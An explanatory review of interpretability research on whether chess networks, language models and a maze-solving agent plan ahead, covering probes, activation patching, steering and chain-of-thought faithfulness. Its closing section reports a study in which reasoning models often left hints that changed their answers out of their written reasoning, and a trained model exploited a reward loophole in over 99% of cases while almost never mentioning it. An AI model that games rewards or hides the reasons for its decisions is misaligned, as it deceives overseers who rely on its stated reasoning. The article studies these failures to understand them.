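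To test this with activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second version of each puzzle, with a difference that look-ahead would detect but rules of thumb would miss. A program made small changes to each puzzle, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece. It kept the changes that lowered Leela's probability for the best move to under 10% but hardly affected the smaller network. The researchers then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

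In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 mattered most in the late layers. The averages over all the puzzles followed the same pattern.

The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the best move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15. A fall of that size would take a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

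For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The average loss was only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

They also found one route this information takes. Leela's transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, with 24 in each layer. Each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square takes in from every other square. In head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's is often large. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight from h4 to g6.

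Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Some connect squares that a rook could move between, and others do the same for knights or bishops. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the square it lands on. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

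Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square given the first's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching and zeroed-weight experiments show that Leela also uses information stored at the third move's landing square.

### What solved puzzles leave out

Jenner and colleagues needed to know which future moves to look for, so they used only puzzles that Leela solves. If Leela fails a puzzle, it may have looked ahead along some other line. But in the puzzles they used, the look-ahead and the final move always agreed, so the study couldn't show what happens when they differ.

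The selection also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These made up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects were generally much weaker when the reply landed on a different square, and in those puzzles the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 weights combined.

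The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it left open whether Leela compares several lines, which the researchers would call search.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe could read it from Leela only slightly better than from a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

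How much each head mattered depended heavily on the pattern of the moves. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles like the knight example, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to another square. When three moves landed on three different squares, no single head stood out. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that don't.

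Cruz found similar effects at different distances. A pattern that activates attention head L12H12 in moves one to three can also activate it in moves three to five. This suggests a general mechanism, but that mechanism may be pattern recognition, and the study leaves open whether the network is planning.

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves at least a 30% chance. Each move also needed a clear continuation, and the two lines had to use different squares. Only about 600 puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move.

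This is evidence that the network looks ahead along both lines, but not that it compares their outcomes. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of the two leading moves will tend to strengthen the other.

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 carried information back along the best line in puzzles where Leela chose a different move. This suggested that look-ahead could work normally without determining the move.

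### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined such cases with the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. Normally, the network's final stage turns the last layer's activations into an answer. The logit lens gives that stage an earlier layer's activations instead, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer.

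This is harder with Leela because it rescales its activations within every layer, so those from an early layer aren't in the right form for the final stage. Sandmann and colleagues therefore applied each remaining layer's rescaling to the activations but left out everything the layer would add.

A tournament between the resulting policies tested whether they made sense. The policy read from the input alone had a rating of 351, and ratings rose to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Until about layer 12, the policies' rankings of the moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking, so the early policies weren't just less certain versions of the final one.

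Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move is Leela's top choice after some earlier layer but not at the end. They selected difficult puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen:

| Policy read after | Queen captures on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
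|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network ends up retreating the queen, which leaves Black in a losing position.

In 87% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and its first move is usually a check, a capture or both. In 68% of forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Leela often drops the correct move very late in its computation. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention heads, and only the final processing step after them displaces it.

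### Had the network really found the solution?

Look-ahead may fail in these puzzles, and an earlier layer may get the right move by luck. Early layers tend to favour captures, and many of the solutions are captures. In the example, the queen capture already ranked first after layer 0, which is too early to credit to the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in the middle layers.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, though smaller than in solved puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their measure, look-ahead influenced the output in 86% of the puzzles usable for patching. In the queen puzzle, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8%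 to 1.0%.

These tests show that look-ahead supports the correct move, but the move might have ranked first without that support. To check this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Setting the L12H12 weight to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also zeroing the matching weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Zeroing all the other weights in L12H12 instead removed the move from first place in only 9.8%.

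So the earlier answer required look-ahead in a large minority of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the information can also pass through other parts of the network. For the remaining puzzles, the tests can't rule out that a bias toward checks and captures would have been enough.

In forgotten puzzles, the network puts the player's chance of winning from the starting position at only 21.6% on average, but at 75.6% after the correct move. In 97% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The network can thus usually identify the better position once the moves have been played, but its estimate for the starting position doesn't reflect a win that one part of the network has helped to find.

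### A late shift toward safe play

Since the lost solutions are mostly sacrifices and attacks, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They measured this with formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine that scores features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, the preference of layer ℓ is

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the policy read from layer ℓ gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 80% to a quiet move that raises the king's safety by 10 points and 20% to a sacrifice that lowers it by 30. Its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the two moves were equally likely, it would be −10.

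Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the network to lose solutions, the researchers steered its activations. They calculated which change in a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a feature, then pushed the activations in that direction or the opposite one. They tried different features, layers and strengths on a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. This change was made at layer 13 and was about half as large as the activations.

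On the general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that also appeared in the general set.

### Other ways to read the steering result

The researchers tested 50 random directions on the general puzzles, choosing the best strength for each layer in the same way. They needed this comparison because a strong push in any direction might recover some puzzles just by disturbing the network enough to change a wrong move. The safety-related directions did substantially better than the random ones, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain.

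A more serious possibility is that steering only makes the network play more checks, captures and sacrifices. The solutions to 98% of forgotten puzzles begin with one of these moves, so playing them more often would solve many puzzles even if the network had no stored solution to recover. Features that better identified such moves tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was moderate. Three of the four safety-related features worked clearly better than this relationship predicted, while the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

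This suggests that how the network responds to danger matters, as well as the type of move. But the same steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the solution. Those puzzles had no earlier correct top choice to restore, so steering must do more than undo an override. We therefore can't assume that all of the 71.7% are solutions that the network had found and then overridden.

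Steering early in the network gave similar results, and the researchers think it worked mainly by weakening the late override. When they made the network favour attacks on the opponent's king at layer 2, it solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. If this had worked by helping the network find better solutions, the correct move should have become stronger in the middle layers. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that the steering recovered, the correct move hardly strengthened there, and about three quarters of the gain came in the last layer, which supports their explanation.

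Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded the correct move. Like AlphaZero's, Leela's policy learns to match the results of tree searches, so it could have learned to play the safe move if those searches also favored it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move.

They think the network instead learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games, and applies it even in the rare positions where safety is wrong. The last layer helps in other positions. In the solved puzzles, the policy read after layer 13 ranks the correct move first only 76.7% of the time, and the last layer corrects the rest.

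There is therefore good evidence that a late preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but less is known about how that preference works. The researchers haven't identified the calculation in the last layer that implements it. They found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, but did the patching and steering on only one. Stockfish's formulas are human descriptions of safety, and the network may represent safety differently.

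### A correct mechanism and a wrong explanation

Suppose a user asks why Leela retreated its queen instead of capturing on f1. A researcher who knew only about L12H12 could show that the network looks ahead along the winning line and that this makes the capture more likely. Both statements would be true, but they would lead the user to expect the capture. A faithful explanation also has to include whatever in the last two layers cut the capture's probability from 88% to 6%.

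Delivery robot B similarly did not act on its prediction. It predicted that the bridge would be faster but took another route, so someone who had found only that prediction would have got the route wrong.

One safeguard is to use the mechanism to predict the agent's action, including in cases where the agent fails. The rule that the network plays the move its look-ahead supports always holds for Leela's solved puzzles because of how the researchers chose them, but it fails for the forgotten puzzles.

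The explanation changes again when Leela plays with its search switched on. The policy then serves only as the prior, and the search can discover that a sacrifice works. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often the engine solved the forgotten puzzles with different amounts of search. They compared the normal prior with one read after layer 13:

| Limit on positions searched | Normal prior | Prior read after layer 13 |
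|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a limit of one position, the engine plays the policy's top move, so with the normal prior it fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. With a limit of 2,048 positions, it finds nearly all the solutions, and the last layer's main effect is to increase the search needed to find them.

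## Language models: a future word can be readable without being used

Researchers who looked for future moves in Leela knew which squares to examine. Language models use the same transformer design, but text has no board, so it is less obvious where a plan would be.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a mark such as a line break. The model keeps a list of activations for every token so far, as Leela does for every square. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

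This procedure doesn't require the model to choose a later word in advance, but sometimes the right next word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if "accountant" comes next and "a" if "bookkeeper" does. Similarly, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to end in a word that both rhymes and makes sense. If the model ignores the rhyme until the last word, there may be no word that does both.

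Articles and rhymes make clean tests because researchers know roughly where the later word will appear and how it must sound. Researchers can also change the sound while hardly changing the meaning, for example by ending the first line with "fear" instead of "fright".

### What counts as planning a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require two things of a model that plans without writing its plan down:

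1. Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to lead up to the word with a context that suits it.

Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the first condition holds. But the second condition fails, because the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

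A probe that predicts a later word doesn't show that either condition holds. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

### Features and transcoders

A single unit in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find the representation of one word. Many researchers therefore train a transcoder, an additional network that imitates an MLP. It turns the MLP's input h into a much longer list z, and uses z to predict the MLP's output h′:

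z = f(W₁h + b₁),  h′ ≈ W₂z + b₂.

The function f can, for example, set negative values to zero. Training makes the predictions accurate while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then trace how features activate one another and affect the output. The resulting diagram of the calculation is called a circuit.

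The diagram describes the imitation, not the original model, and it treats the attention heads' choice of tokens as fixed. Researchers therefore check it by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

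Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", it could end with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

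The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its end, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Some of the new lines led up to the word naturally, such as "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", but others didn't, such as one about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% therefore measures forward planning better than backward planning.

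Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. They also chose their case studies from the successes, and estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of mechanism in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They traced circuits in five versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B). Their test of the choice between "a" and "an" has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 call for "an".

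All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote "a" every time. Larger models did steadily better where "an" was correct, but only the 14B model got more than 80% of those cases right.

In the 14B model's circuit for the financial records example, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an", which make "an" more likely. To test such circuits, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero in cases the models had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five raised that probability considerably, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", which the models are more likely to output anyway.

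The effects of the "accountant" features were much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so much of their influence passes through the features for saying "an". This is evidence against the idea that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words so often occur together. The models might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen found similar circuits for choosing "is" in "there is 1 dog", where that explanation is less plausible. In that test, small models could work out the number but failed to prepare for it, writing "there are 1 dog".

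Later evidence suggests that even small models choose "a" or "an" to fit the word they expect next, when that word is easy to guess. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion weights on sentences from Wikipedia. They trained a simple map from the activations just before the article to the activations from which the model predicts the following word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the right word about 90% of the time. They then changed only the part of the activations that represented whether the coming word starts with a vowel sound. In the best layers, this switched the model's choice between "a" and "an" in 84–90% of cases.

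Kim and Lee used only sentences where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly, while Hanna and Ameisen's models had to infer the word from a description. That probably explains much of the difference between the small models' results.

Asking the models would not have revealed this mechanism. When Kim and Lee gave the models made-up words and varied the same vowel information, the models' choice of article shifted strongly, but their answers about whether the word began with a vowel sound changed only weakly and inconsistently.

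### Qwen-3 looks up the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen generated the first lines of 985 couplets and had the models complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

Its usual circuit differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark a line's approaching end activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward. Suppressing these features cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20%, even on couplets they had originally rhymed.

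To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the new second line led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the new one, and had the model finish each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the new line led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when finishing the new line than the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both. The new rhyme had changed the middle of the line, but apparently not in a way that made the model more likely to end on that rhyme.

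Some circuits contained a feature for a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in children's stories, the model sometimes wrote text that led up to the word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained the word in a context adapted to it.

### A rhyme at the line break

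Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with activation patching in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line.

At the line break, the largest model in each family had clear information about the coming rhyme. Probes were much more accurate there than at the first word of the second line, and in Gemma-3 this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. The rhyming word was about eight tokens away on average, but in ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

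Ma and Rui then paired prompts, such as one ending in "fright" with one ending in "fear". They copied activations from the second prompt into the first, either at the rhyming word or at the line break, and counted how often the model's line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the results for four of the models, with all layers copied at once.

| Model | Copied at the rhyming word | Copied at the line break |
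|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. When the researchers copied one layer at a time, the rhyming word lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gained it. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information from the rhyming word to the line break. Copying only what these heads transferred changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, while copying from random sets of heads had no effect.

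The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain (the 63% has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%). But no other model showed an effect close to that size at the line break.

### Why a probe can succeed anyway

Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply accumulate information. If an attention head copies the sound of "fright" to the line break, a probe there can predict a rhyming word like "night". But "fright" is still in the text, so the model can attend to it directly when it produces the rhyme, without using the copy.

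Suppose a delivery robot records a bridge closure in both its route planner and its maintenance log, but chooses its route using only the planner. A probe could read the closure from the log, but changing the log wouldn't change the route.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well in some models, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. The rest of the story was still in the prompt, so the model could presumably work out a suitable animal again when it reached that point in the sentence.

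A probe can also read activations in a way that the model doesn't. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, during training, the activations of the language model Pythia-6.9B distinguished singular from plural subjects before the model's output did. A probe learns whichever direction in the activations best separates the two cases, but the model's output stage can use only the direction set by its own weights, which may not yet align with the probe's.

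### Why the studies seem to disagree

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and described implicit planning as universal among them. They steered the models from one rhyme toward another by changing the activations at a single token.

Their results on where steering works largely match Ma and Rui's. Steering at the rhyming word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. But success at the rhyming word doesn't show that a model plans, because steering there would also work on a model that stored the sound and retrieved it at the last moment, as Qwen-3 mostly seems to do.

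The papers disagree about backward planning, which Maar and colleagues report in every model they tested and Hanna and Ameisen barely found in couplets. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line had led up to that rhyme. But a model that kept writing until a rhyming word happened to fit, and then ended the line, would also beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter because the new line has to suit the new rhyme better than the original line does.

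The evidence is stronger for Gemma2 9B. Steering at the line break changed the words the model was likely to produce in the middle of the second line, for example from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in golden light". In four such examples, copying the steered activity of just two attention heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the change.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B use the line break, while most other models tested don't. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma models treat a comma and a line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but Gemma-3-12B showed no effect. Ma and Rui don't settle on a cause.

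Finally, the studies looked for different things. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, while Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme. Ma and Rui's result therefore shows that Gemma-3-27B uses a rhyming sound stored at the line break, but not that it has chosen a word by then.

### From words to actions

A planned word is more like a destination than a route, since the model still has to find words that lead there, such as "like" on the way to "rabbit". But the model writes every word itself, so nothing can block its way as a closed bridge can block a robot's. These studies also don't show a model comparing the predicted results of "rabbit" and "habit" and choosing the better one. They therefore don't meet the standard Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban network, which includes evaluating plans by their predicted consequences.

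Larger models may plan more, since Qwen-3 14B is small by current standards and planning improved with model size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct article even when the model predicts the wrong one. Reinforcement learning may encourage it more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

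Two studies from late 2026 look beyond single words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on overall frequencies. Beyond the next event, though, they did no better than predictors that used only the text so far. The longer-range predictions may therefore come from cues already in the story, such as an unresolved quarrel, rather than from a plan.

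The researchers also steered two of the models toward or away from events that change relationships. In OLMo, a fairly strong push toward such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where probes could predict these events about as well as in OLMo, strong pushes in both directions lowered the share, and the text often broke down. The OLMo result shows that steering can change the mix of events, but not that the model normally uses this information to plan them.

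*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studies a case closer to an agent's choices. Sion had a language model choose between paths in small symbolic worlds and used probes to look for where the rejected paths would have led. In the main test, on 293 pairs of cases, the probe scored 2%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice.

A follow-up showed how the success of such probes can mislead. A probe that can tell which option the model chose may be able to work out the rejected one by elimination. With delivery robot A, a probe that detected only "road" could correctly identify the bridge as the alternative, even if the robot had never considered it.

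Sion then built pairs of worlds that differed in which of two rejected paths continued, while the choice and the information about the candidates stayed the same. In the condition that best ruled out such shortcuts, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. Sion stresses that this doesn't show the model ignored the other paths, because a different probe might have found them.

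## Language-model agents: their maps, goals and stated reasons

A language-model agent chooses actions as well as words, and it usually writes out some reasoning before each action. Investigators can therefore look for its plan in both its activations and its written reasoning. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of a model navigating mazes.

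### A language model in a maze

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. The researchers gave it each maze as a grid of symbols for walls, open floor, its own position and the goal, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote some reasoning, chose one move and received the updated grid. The prompt contained only the current grid, so the model had to work out each move from scratch.

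The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side, with six wall densities, from no walls to a full maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the agent 10 times on each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the optimal moves and counted how often the agent made one. The agent moved optimally 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The share fell from 100% on grids without walls to 66.6% in full mazes.

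Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no measurable difference. So the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the right, which would work on some grids but fail on their mirror images.

### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key.

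They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one route. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an agent with no preference. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Even on grids with no door, it described how keys and doors work and included the rule that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door.

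The detours raise the same question as the two delivery robots. The agent may believe it will need the key, or it may be drawn to keys regardless of what it believes. Telling it that the key is useless would help distinguish these explanations, since this should stop the detours only if a mistaken belief causes them.

### The agent's map

To find out what information about the maze the model had encoded, the researchers trained a probe on activations from just before the model began to reason. The probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

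A probe made from a small neural network labelled about 70% of squares correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on the 11×11 grids. A simpler linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly on those grids. The gap suggests that the model stores the map in a form that is hard to read, but a more powerful probe can also infer more of the map itself instead of reading it from the model.

The maps were blurry. The probe recognised the goal square in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was worse at finding walls. When it had to pick a single square for the agent or the goal, it was less than two steps off on average, even on the 15×15 grids.

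They then checked the agent's moves against these maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is directly to the agent's right, but the map places it one row higher. Moving up is a mistake on the real grid but makes sense on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze and don't show that it lacks a goal.

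There are two reasons to discount this figure. In open areas, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some mistakes will fit a wrong map by luck. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did in almost every condition. On the 7×7 grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded map. The agent evidently uses information that the probe doesn't recover, probably because it can look back at the grid in the prompt while it reasons.

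### What changes after reasoning

The researchers also probed activations from just after the reasoning, when the model was about to give its move. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Random guessing would score 25% on the next move.

This decoder predicted ten moves at once, so it couldn't build later moves on its earlier guesses. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with activations from before the reasoning, though it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the maze toward the immediate move.

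A decoder might predict five moves without having found a plan. The agent chose each move separately, from a new prompt, so it didn't have to decide on them in advance. If the activations contain the rough positions of the agent and the goal, a decoder can learn which way the agent usually goes. The researchers point out that larger decoders didn't consistently do better, though we would expect them to if the decoder were solving the maze itself. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the decoder learned only a rough direction, because it wouldn't have to be large to do so.

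They also tried activation patching, using pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. They copied activations from one run into the other at a single layer. In 456 attempts, the agent's move never changed.

Copying all layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Copying there is close to replacing the whole maze or the answer, so it reveals little about the steps in between. Patching had no effect at the end of the prompt, where the probe had read the map. Similarly, in most of the rhyming models in the previous section, the rhyme could be read at the line break, but the model did not depend on it there.

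### Is this enough to attribute a goal?

Someone can predict most of this agent's moves by assuming that it is trying to reach the goal square, with limited skill and a tendency to go after keys.

There is much weaker evidence that the model's internal representation of the goal drives its moves. In the Sokoban network, researchers changed a planned route and the network followed the new one. The equivalent result here would be to move the goal in the model's internal map and see the agent head for the new square. The patching experiments did not produce this result, and Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

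The researchers also knew the agent's goal, because they had written it in the prompt. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that when the goal is unknown, behaviour alone fits any goal if we assume a suitable planner. A decoded map could show what the agent believes and so rule out explanations that depend on different beliefs, but only if the agent acts on that map.

### Reasoning the model needs

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. It looks like an explanation of the decision and may be one, but it can also include reasons that did not affect the decision.

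Suppose delivery robot A is a language-model agent. It writes that the bridge would take 25 minutes on average and the road 20, and then takes the road. It may have used these written estimates to compare the routes, or it may have already chosen the road and written them as a justification. To find out, we could change the 25 to 15 and let the robot continue. If it now takes the bridge, its choice depended on the written estimate, but if it still takes the road, the estimate probably didn't affect the choice.

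Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023. They cut the models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

The maze study contains some indirect evidence that the model's written reasoning affected its moves. By the end of its reasoning, the model gave its chosen move a probability of nearly 100%, yet repeated runs on the same grid sometimes ended in different moves. The prompt was identical, so the difference must have arisen while the model was writing its reasoning.

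A chain of thought can also be necessary for a decision but omit some of the reasons for it. Robot B could write down the correct travel times, use them in its calculation and never mention its penalty for bridges. Changing the written times might change its route, but the dispatcher would still not know that the penalty was the main reason for the route it chose.

### How often models mention a hint

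Most recent tests look for omissions of this kind. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint presumably influenced its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. It learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks its reasoning mentioned the loophole in less than 2% of cases.

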